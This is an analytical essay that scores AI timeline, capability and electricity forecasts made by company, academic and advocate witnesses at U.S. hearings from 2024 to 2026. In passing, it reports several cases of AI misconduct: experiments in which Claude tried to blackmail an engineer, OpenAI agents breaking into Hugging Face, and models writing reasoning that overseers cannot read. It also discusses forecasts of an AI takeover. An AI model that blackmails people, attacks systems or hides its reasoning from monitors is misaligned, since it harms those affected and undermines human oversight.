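The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

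In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the answer to be $n^2$.

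Most paid work can't be checked by a computer the way a proof can. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on work closer to ordinary jobs. Its 240 projects are ones that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animating a video or drawing up plans for a building. The median project took a freelancer about eleven and a half hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index first appeared, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for a new model and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

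OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks assigned by staff. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from an estimated 23% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

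AI can now settle a question that mathematicians couldn't answer for 167 years, but it still fails at more than half of the tasks a researcher might finish in an afternoon. Whether a forecast of "powerful" AI came true depends a lot on which kind of task the witness had in mind.

### Insiders before the Senate, September 2024

On September 17, 2024, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Sam Altman and Dario Amodei heard from AI company insiders. William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years there, so he counts as an advocate. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023, but she counts as an academic witness because the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) gives her post at Georgetown University.

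In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told senators that many people at the leading companies expected to reach AGI in one or two decades, and that some thought it could take only one to three years. She said she did not know how long there was, but wanted Congress to treat human-level AI within a decade or two as a real possibility and start preparing. She reported other people's forecasts and gave no date of her own to score. AGI had not arrived by September 2025, the early end of the one-to-three-year range, which runs to September 2027.

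Senator Richard Blumenthal left out her qualifier "some" when he told the room, before any witness had spoken, that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*, an unofficial record of the hearing). He had also shortened the witnesses' timelines in July 2023, until Yoshua Bengio corrected him.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) called it "plausible" that somebody could build AGI "in as little as three years". He used the definition that Greg Brockman had given Congress in 2018, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and explained that this meant AI that could act alone for long periods and do most of the jobs people do. As worded, the forecast can't be proved wrong, because something can be plausible and still not happen.

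His main evidence was OpenAI's new model, o1, which he said had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science contest to winning a gold medal. That was generous, because the model reached the gold standard only when it could submit 10,000 attempts per problem. With the 50 that contestants are allowed, it finished around the middle. But he was right that the models were improving, and a year later an OpenAI system reached the gold standard under the ordinary limit.

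Saunders became more precise at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. He said there was "at least a 10% chance" of something capable of causing a catastrophe in roughly three years, but that it would probably take longer. Hardly anyone else in the sample attached a probability to a deadline. Saunders also, unusually, became more cautious when a senator pressed him, whereas Amodei had gone from a "substantial risk" in writing to "likely" when speaking.

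The probability is still awkward to score because "at least 10%" would also cover 60%. Treating it as 10% gives him a Brier score of 0.81 if the predicted event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The deadline is slightly unclear too. He was explaining why he had left OpenAI, so his three years may run from early 2024 rather than from the hearing.

The event Saunders forecast is the hardest part of his prediction to define. Earlier in the hearing, he had given examples of models with catastrophic risks, such as models that could help novices make biological weapons and models that could carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a model as possibly able to help novices make biological weapons, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. Judged by his examples, the event he gave at least a 10% chance has arguably already happened. AGI has not been built,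 but that part of his forecast is not yet due.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of which way the evidence points on AGI. A percentage can't rise in a straight line forever, so it is better to look at the odds of success. On a logarithmic scale, they rose by

$$\ln\frac{0.413}{0.587}-\ln\frac{0.025}{0.975}\approx 3.3$$

in a little over 12 months. At that rate, the best agent would pass on 90% of the projects by about the end of August 2027, just before three years from Saunders's testimony. This is a curve through two points, and I would not bet much on it. The remaining projects may be the hard ones. The index also leaves out physical work, and "most jobs" must include a good deal of nursing, cooking and driving. Still, his three years look less far-fetched now than they did in 2024.

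Another witness, Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, said she didn't know what it would mean for AI to have human-level intelligence. She preferred to ask how well a system does at particular tasks that matter to people. OpenAI's figures support her approach, since a legislator would learn very little about either kind of work from an average of 79% and 25%.

### Eric Schmidt, April 2025

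Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 9, 2025 as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy nonprofit. That makes him an advocate under the sorting rule, but the label fits him badly because he repeatedly referred to "our industry" and mentioned that he was investing in fusion power.

His best forecast was about mathematics. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's official transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he says the industry was building "in the next year" AI mathematicians as good as the top graduate students. The deadline was therefore April 2026. By that January, AI had begun to settle some of the minor problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart,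 and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Few graduate students ever do anything comparable. The forecast came true, although the clearest evidence arrived about a month after the deadline.

Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, named mathematics and programming as the fields where AI could improve fastest, and gave a good reason. A system can check a proof or run a program without doing an experiment in the outside world, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. The system can then learn from its own correct answers, and needs only electricity to continue. This partly explains why AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably satisfy a client who wanted a short animation, since no program can check whether the client will like it.

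Schmidt also said that AI programmers "will replace traditional software programmers", and that this was coming very quickly. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but software companies still employ many people. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be checked.

He became firmer about human-level AI as the morning went on. In his written statement, he called the arrival of AGI difficult to predict. In his opening remarks, he said some people expected human-level intelligence within three to four years, and that the industry believed superintelligence, meaning AI cleverer than people, "could occur within a decade". A few minutes later he told the chairman, Brett Guthrie, and his colleagues, "Every one of you will see it." Two of the members present were 80, so taken literally, this implies a fairly short timeline. None of these forecasts is due before 2028. The quick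 progress since he spoke makes the three-to-four-year estimate more plausible, but he attributed it to others and did not say whether he agreed.

Alexandr Wang, who ran the data firm Scale AI, testified that he expected AI to affect national security first through hacking, with powerful AI attacking American systems. He gave no date. Seven months later, Anthropic reported a Chinese hacking campaign that relied on Claude, and events since then have roughly followed the order he predicted.

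### Sam Altman returns, May 2025

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, alongside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. His opening statement, in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), contains very little that anyone could score. He said AI would be "at least as big as the internet, maybe bigger", but didn't say how to measure that or when it would happen. He also expected the next decade to be about "abundant intelligence and abundant energy", which is hardly specific enough to count as a forecast.

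He had been more definite in a blog post that January, where he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and that the first AI agents might join the workforce during 2025.

Altman also made a more concrete forecast. He had just visited Abilene, Texas, and said the site OpenAI and its partners were building there would be the largest AI training facility in the world. The developers planned to finish the original site by the middle of 2026. In September 2026, however, the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, at an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the planned completion date is a fair deadline, Altman's forecast did not come true. Forecasts about one's own company's projects are normally the safest kind, but this one also depended on what rivals were building.

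### Jack Clark's 18 months

Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on June 25, 2025. In the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he gives his forecast five times in about an hour and a half.

| When he said it | What was coming | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | AI like "a country of geniuses in a data center" | "Could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027 |
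| To Darin LaHood | "Extremely powerful systems" and "truly transformative technology" | "The coming 18 months or so", end of 2026 |
| To Seth Moulton | "Very powerful systems" | "Single-digit years" |
| To Jill Tokuda | "Truly powerful systems" | "Several years" |
| To Ro Khanna | "Powerful AI" | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

Clark's forecast should be scored against the end of 2026. He gave that date three times, once in prepared remarks, and told Khanna that these were the timelines he had been speaking about. He also said "single-digit years", which could mean 2034. Using that later date could protect him from a bad verdict, but it would be unfair to everybody else in the sample.

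Like Schmidt, he grew firmer under questioning. He said in his opening statement that such AI "could be buildable", but told LaHood later in the hearing that it was "going to be built".

His words also set two quite different tests. He first told members that "powerful AI" meant systems that were a major advance on those of the day, which is a loose definition. The phrase about a country of geniuses, from a 2024 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more demanding. Clark did not explain it aloud, but in March 2025 Anthropic had told the White House that by late 2026 or early 2027 it expected systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, engineering and mathematics. They would use any software that a person at a computer can, and control laboratory equipment through it. They would work on their own for hours, days or even weeks, asking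 for guidance when they needed it, like a very capable employee.

The verdict depends on the definition used. The last row below uses Saunders's test, which Clark did not propose, but many listeners probably had something like it in mind.

| What "powerful AI" has to mean | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A major advance on the AI of June 2025 | Proofs of famous problems, and a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Borne out |
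| A country of geniuses, as Anthropic described it | Genius in mathematics and thousands of agents working together, but much less reliable than a capable employee | Partly borne out |
| AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | The best agent fails at more than half of the freelance projects | Not borne out |

The loose test is easy to pass in principle, since AI gets better every year, but this advance was far larger than usual for an 18-month period. When Clark spoke, no AI system had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so the following month, and 16 months after that Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. "Extremely powerful" is a fair description of a system that can do this.

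There is a good case for a full "borne out" on the demanding test too. Clark said the technology would be buildable, not that it would be on sale, and the laboratories have stronger models than they release, including one that found several of the best mathematical results. Ten thousand agents also solved a famous problem in less than four days, which sounds a lot like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Clark's forecast also runs until early 2027.

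The objection is that Anthropic's description covered most disciplines, not only mathematics. The evidence is much thinner for biology and engineering, where ideas have to be tested physically. The comparison with a capable employee is a bigger problem, because OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, which would be a poor record for a new employee. Better unreleased models could narrow the gap, but OpenAI's figures already come from inside a leading laboratory.

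The forecast Clark gave to LaHood has already been borne out, and the one in his opening statement has been partly borne out. A new model could still improve the second verdict before the deadline, which is about three weeks away.

Either way, Clark made a bold forecast that named an ability and a date, and he was close. In a large 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. That is a much stricter test than Clark's, but it gives an idea of how far his 18-month forecast was from ordinary opinion in the field. Brockman's 2018 forecast of computing power was far too high because he extended a steep trend without considering what it would cost.

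Clark also had an advantage over other witnesses, because Anthropic was building the systems he described. Two of the best pieces of evidence in his favour, the Riemann proof and the 41.3%, come from its own models. The forecast therefore shows that he knew where his company's work was heading. It also suited Anthropic, though that didn't make it wrong. A short deadline strengthened the case for his requests that Congress keep advanced chips out of China, test models for dangerous abilities and build power supplies quickly.

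### What Clark left vague

Clark was much less forthcoming about what powerful AI would do to people. When Shontel Brown asked which sectors and communities were most at risk, he said that AI currently mostly helped people do more and that there would be "other impacts" later. A few weeks earlier, his boss, Amodei, had given Axios a much starker forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi complained that Clark answered as if Amodei had never made that prediction. The complaint seems fair, because Brown got a weaker forecast from an expert witness than Axios had already published.

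Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry about experiments in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark told him not to, because companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. If it happened in American systems, he said, "You will know about it". That prediction has proved partly right. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face within weeks, but OpenAI didn't know about it while it was happening.

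### Mark Beall and superintelligence

Mark Beall, an advocate at the AI Policy Network, told the same hearing that the United States was in two races: the familiar competition with China for commercial and military advantage, and the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. In his written statement, he warned that superintelligent systems could destroy electrical grids or create incurable viruses, but he gave no date. In his spoken testimony, he called superintelligence a theoretical technology that "could come about in the next several years". That claim can't be checked because he said only that it "could" happen, and he admitted that nobody knew the timeline.

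When Nathaniel Moran asked for a red line, Beall chose the point at which an AI system can build its own successors. He didn't predict when that would happen, so he earns no credit for timing, but it was a good milestone to watch. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still decide what the laboratories build next, though AI does a growing share of the work.

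The other witness, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, said it was difficult, "if not impossible", to predict how AI would develop. Like Beall, he counts as an advocate because he runs a policy nonprofit. His remark can't be scored. Most of the committee probably shared his view, but it didn't help them assess Clark's deadline, which was then 18 months away.

### How many gigawatts?

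Witnesses also forecast how much electricity AI would need. Schmidt told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that, on the estimate he thought most likely, data centres would require "an additional 29 gigawatts" by 2027 and "67 more gigawatts by 2030". A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Both figures appear in the official transcript but not in his written statement, and he didn't name their source.

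The same transcript has him saying that many people expected the industry's share of electricity generation to go from 3% to 99%. He can't have meant it. American power stations produce about 490 gigawatts on average, so even if data centres added 29 gigawatts and then another 67, and ran them all day and night, the addition would come to

$$\frac{29+67}{490}\approx 20\%$$

of the total. He probably meant 9%, a widely quoted estimate for 2030. Nobody on the committee seems to have queried it before the questions moved on, and the 99% is now in the official record.

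Clark gave a higher number for an earlier date, telling Ritchie Torres that the AI industry needed 50 gigawatts by 2027. He described this to Moran as 50 gigawatts of "net new capacity" for the most advanced AI models, which is a harder target. A month later, an Anthropic report put the country's need at the same 50 gigawatts, but by 2028.

David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, counts as an academic witness because he appeared for Columbia University. He cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

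None of these forecasts is due yet, but the evidence already favours some of them.

| Forecast | Due | Which way the evidence points |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt: 29 gigawatts more | 2027 | On course if it means capacity, probably too high if it means average use |
| Schmidt: 67 gigawatts more | 2030 | On course if the 67 includes the earlier 29, uncertain if it doesn't |
| Clark: 50 gigawatts of new capacity for frontier AI | 2027 | Probably too high or too early |
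| Turk: 6.7% to 12% of US electricity | 2028 | Likely to fall within the range |

The best comparison for Schmidt's forecast comes from 451 Research, part of S&P Global. In October 2025 it estimated that American data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency, would need about 62 gigawatts from the grid by the end of that year, up from about 50 a year earlier. It projected 76 gigawatts for 2026, 108 for 2028 and 134 for 2030. On that projection, demand would pass Schmidt's first figure, about 80 gigawatts, in 2027. By 2030 it would have grown by 84 gigawatts since the end of 2024, which is more than the 67 Schmidt forecast but less than 96, the total if he meant 67 on top of the 29.

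These figures measure how much power the sites might draw at once. Data centres use much less on average, because some equipment sits idle and operators keep a margin. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that they used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or about 20 gigawatts on average. If Schmidt meant 29 gigawatts of continuous use, he was predicting that the industry would more than double its consumption by 2027, which looks too fast. A committee planning power stations would need to know whether he meant peak or average use, and could have asked him.

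Turk's range is safer because it is wide. Data centres' share of electricity has to grow by about 9% a year from 2023 to reach the bottom of the range, and by about 22% a year to reach the top. The 451 Research figures imply that capacity grew by about 22% in 2025, so the upper half of the range seems quite possible if actual use keeps pace.

Clark's figure of 50 gigawatts is the hardest to reach. It would take more than 50 sites the size of Colossus 2, the largest in operation in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated the worldwide power capacity of AI chips at around 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including China's chips and everyone's older ones. The industry as a whole could plausibly reach 50 gigawatts in 2027, which would match what Clark told Torres. But he told Moran it would be 50 new gigawatts in the United States for frontier AI alone, and that looks out of reach by then.

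Clark's forecast is also hard to score because he said what the industry would *need*. If companies build only 30 gigawatts, he can reply that they needed 50 and had to make do. The fairest test is how much capacity is running by the date, because that is what a legislator would have been planning for. Clark had some reason to aim high. He told Raja Krishnamoorthi that every frontier company had underestimated its own need for computing power for two and a half years. But his prediction about AI itself seems to be coming true with much less electricity than he said it would need.

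## 2026: forecasts that are not yet due

Jack Clark's forecast comes due at the end of December 2026. Witnesses who testified that September and October mostly made forecasts for later dates, so it is too early to score them. But now is a good time to decide how to score those forecasts, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

### The Senate hearing of September 2026

On September 30, eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). None of the five witnesses worked for a leading AI laboratory.

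Daniel Kokotajlo gave the clearest forecast. Part of his job at OpenAI had been to forecast AI. He resigned in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, so he counts as an advocate. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies were starting to train AI to do the whole research process. He thought they could succeed any year now, and his guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

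Kokotajlo also said that if companies automated their research, they would have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, which means hundreds of thousands of agents. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* omits this condition and says that AI-written code "will eventually produce" such swarms. A scorer who relied on the news report would be scoring an unconditional forecast that Kokotajlo didn't make.

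He also claimed that people would soon lose the ability to understand models by reading their written reasoning. He gave no date, so this can't be checked.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told senators that laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That is nearly the same deadline as Kokotajlo's, but the forecast can't be checked because Hobbhahn said "could". Senator Ruben Gallego then asked how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." His answer is a claim about 2025 rather than a forecast, and it is true of some passages written by models. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published examples in which OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words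 in very odd ways, though people could still follow most of what it wrote.

The other three witnesses mostly described the present. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stressed what METR, the evaluator Painter leads, had "actually observed". Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, not inventing new kinds. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, expected "a lot of confusing case law" about AI agents, but he said so to a reporter, not in testimony.

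### What would count as automated research?

Kokotajlo's forecast has a probability and a deadline but no test. His group does define an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That covers only coding, and it depends on a choice no company is likely to face. A usable criterion needs something people can observe. It could say that the forecast comes true if, by December 31, 2028, at least one AI company has gone three months in a row in which:

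1. AI systems chose, carried out and wrote up at least 95% of its AI research projects, while people set only the overall goals and budget.
2. Outside evaluators checked a random sample of those projects and found that staff had stepped in to rescue no more than one in 20.
3. The company's models kept improving at least as fast as they had the year before.

The first condition follows Kokotajlo's own comparison of people to the board of directors of a company composed entirely of AIs. The 95% threshold is arbitrary, and someone who thinks "whole" means every project would set it higher. Under the third condition, a company doesn't qualify if it hands its research to AI that does it badly. One way to measure improvement is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5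 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires a company to give outsiders access. Kokotajlo complained to senators that METR had got only six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require evaluators with the same access as employees. Without a requirement like that, the forecast may end up "not checkable" because nobody outside the companies can see what happened.

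The scoring also needs a rule for what happens if governments or companies slow AI down. Kokotajlo cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10%. If Congress forced such a cut and automation had not arrived by 2029, he could reasonably say that his advice had worked. According to the August update, his group's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, but he didn't mention this in his opening statement to the Senate. The forecast should be scored "not checkable" if a binding limit of that size takes effect, but not if there is only a voluntary pledge that changes little.

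Some of the data already exist. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads, and the August update collects estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

| Data | Recent figure | Why it can't settle the forecast alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26%, up from under 1% in February 2026 | Anthropic decides what "leads" means |
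| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided | 46% in October 2026 | Real projects last much longer |
| Speed-up in coding, from a METR study | 1.04 to 1.2 times | People who expected AI to help were less likely to take part |
| Speed-up in coding, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 4 times in April 2026 | Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them |

The two speed-up figures lead to very different dates. The August update suggests a simple model in which the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives

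$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

or about May 2028. Starting from METR's lowest figure instead, the same formula gives spring 2030. Starting from the Anthropic survey, it gives September 2027. So the choice of starting figure alone moves the date by two and a half years, and this is only for coding. The rest of research would have to follow within about seven months of the middle date to meet Kokotajlo's deadline.

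*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but says it is less clear how much full automation would speed up AI progress.

### The score is already known

Whatever happens by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's forecast will get the same Brier score:

$$(0.5-1)^2 = (0.5-0)^2 = 0.25$$

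Anyone else who said 50% would also get 0.25, even without knowing anything about AI, so this forecast alone can't show whether Kokotajlo is good at forecasting. The labels "borne out" and "not borne out" don't fit it either, because he thought both outcomes were equally likely.

The 50% forecast could still help to judge another witness's forecast. If a second witness had told the subcommittee 5%, that witness would score 0.0025 if automation didn't arrive and about 0.90 if it did, so the outcome would show which witness had done better. A 50% chance is also a strong claim to a senator who had assumed it was close to zero, and may be a good reason to act.

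Senators could have learned more by asking for other dates. As an invented example, suppose Kokotajlo had said 25% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2030. His average score would be 0.13 if automation arrived in 2029, 0.30 if it arrived in 2027, and 0.27 if it had not arrived by the end of 2030. Three dates for the same event are not three independent tests, but he would at least score better if he were right.

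### Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts

A committee that wants evidence of Kokotajlo's forecasting skill has to look at his earlier work. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, and he gave a general impression without counting how many predictions came true.

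That next scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and made many numerical predictions. In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They compared how fast each measure had moved with the scenario, and estimated that progress overall ran at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

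| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI had reached it by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

This is more than almost any other witness has done to check their own forecasts, and the authors published their misses. But they also chose what to predict, what to count and how to combine the results, and those choices affect the score considerably. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions equally would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. The authors reported a lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. That choice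 made their forecasts look less accurate, which is some reason to trust it.

The grade for one prediction depends on whether an error in its original graph is corrected. METR measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecast's model, but 66% of the pace in the original graph.

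Outsiders can also disagree about the facts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% that September. That figure is probably higher than other reported scores because the model was allowed several attempts at each problem. Even the 82% score came later than predicted.

All these predictions were also made less than nine months ahead, so they are little evidence of how well Kokotajlo can forecast two years ahead. *AI 2027* gave one detailed scenario without a probability for each event, so its 65% figure measures the speed of progress rather than calibration.

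The August 2026 update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. This may partly reflect faster progress, but the update also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had been well off. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable. The update also lists some newer misses. China had not brought its AI projects together as the scenario described, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public was thinking about AI.

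Kokotajlo's dates have also moved. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project brought his middle estimate for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. Good forecasters should update when the evidence changes, but if senators had asked him about automated research in January, he would probably have given a date at least a year later than the one he gave them in September.

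### The New York City Council, October 2026

Five days after the Senate hearing, Kokotajlo testified again, this time under subpoena, to all 51 members of the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills to regulate AI in the city. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September, testified voluntarily. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

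"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, but his statement had no deadline. When he resigned, the warning had come with one, and International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) put it in the headline. The date matters a great deal to a council deciding what to do this year. If there is a 50% chance of an event within $n$ years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

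$$1-0.5^{1/n}$$

Coxon's forecast works out to about 15% a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, and less than 1% a year if it is the end of the century. Without a date, the forecast can't be checked, because the loss of control could always come later. If anything changes, Coxon could also say the forecast no longer applies, since it only covers what happens "on the current path".

Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June over its contract with the Pentagon, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Gioino reports no deadline for this forecast either. Coxon and Turner had both seen the work from the inside, but they were not a random sample of AI researchers, because people who think the danger is great are more likely to resign and to accept an invitation to talk about it.

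The council also questioned policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of them could put a number on the worst-case risk. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, did not attend despite a subpoena.

The companies' answer may well have been honest, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a number. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The forecast was vague and undated, but it would have given council members something to ask about.

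## Were company leaders, academics or advocates the better forecasters?

Academic witnesses were right most often, but they seldom named a date, and a forecast without a date is very hard to get wrong. Of the forecasts that have a result so far, 13 of 15 from academics came true, compared with 15 of 27 from company witnesses and four of five from advocates. Among forecasts with deadlines, company witnesses were right half the time, and the other two groups made too few to compare.

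### The combined scorecard

The sample contains 101 forecasts from the three groups, and 47 of them have a result.

| Group | Borne out | Partly borne out | Not borne out | Not yet due | Not checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 15 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 46 |
| Academic | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 35 |
| Advocate | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 32 | 8 | 7 | 16 | 38 | 101 |

A forecast that a witness repeated at several hearings counts once. If a witness gave a bold and a cautious version that received different verdicts, as Greg Brockman did on computing power, both count. The table leaves out government witnesses, the Lords committee's own conclusions, remarks that received no verdict, and AGI dates that a witness merely relayed from someone else. A scorer who divided the testimony differently would get somewhat different totals, especially in the "not checkable" column,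 because it is often unclear whether a vague remark is a forecast.

Splitting the 47 results by whether the forecast had a deadline changes the picture a good deal.

| Group | Came true, with a deadline | Came true, without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 9 of 18 | 6 of 9 |
| Academic | 1 of 2 | 12 of 13 |
| Advocate | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| All | 12 of 22 | 20 of 25 |

An undated forecast counts as a success once it comes true, and until then it usually counts as "not checkable". Only one of the 25 undated forecasts failed outright: Chris Urmson's claim that differing state rules would make self-driving cars unworkable across state boundaries. The academics' high success rate comes almost entirely from undated forecasts, which had little chance of failing, so it doesn't show that academics forecast better than company witnesses. Undated forecasts can still be useful, and Danielle Citron's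 warning about sexual deepfakes was one of the most useful forecasts in the sample.

Company witnesses took more risks with their forecasts. They gave a usable deadline for 25 of 46, compared with seven of 20 for advocates and six of 35 for academics. Ranking the groups by success rate alone would penalise company witnesses for giving legislators the dates they needed.

### Types of claim and direction of error

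The table below sorts the 47 results by what the witness forecast. "Ability" means what AI would be able to do, and "deployment" means what companies and the public would do with it or in response to it. "Harm" covers misuse and damage, including claims that a feared harm would not happen. "Quantity" means an amount, such as spending or computing power.

| Type of claim | Borne out | Partly borne out | Not borne out | Had a deadline |
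|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 9 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 14 |
| Deployment | 9 | 1 | 4 | 8 of 14 |
| Harm | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 13 |
| Quantity | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 of 6 |

Forecasts of harm did best, which is surprising because Arb's three science-fiction writers were better at forecasting technology than its effects on society. However, none of the 13 forecasts of harm had a deadline, and many could come true if just a few people somewhere behaved badly, for example by riding in the back seat of a Tesla or cloning a voice to steal money. The gravest warnings, about losing control of AI, are almost all in the "not checkable" column.

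Forecasts of harm make up eight of the academics' 15 results but only two of the companies' 27, so the totals can't show whether academics were better forecasters or chose an easier kind of forecast. Company witnesses did slightly better on forecasts of what AI would be able to do, with six of nine borne out and the other three partly borne out, while two of the academics' four were borne out.

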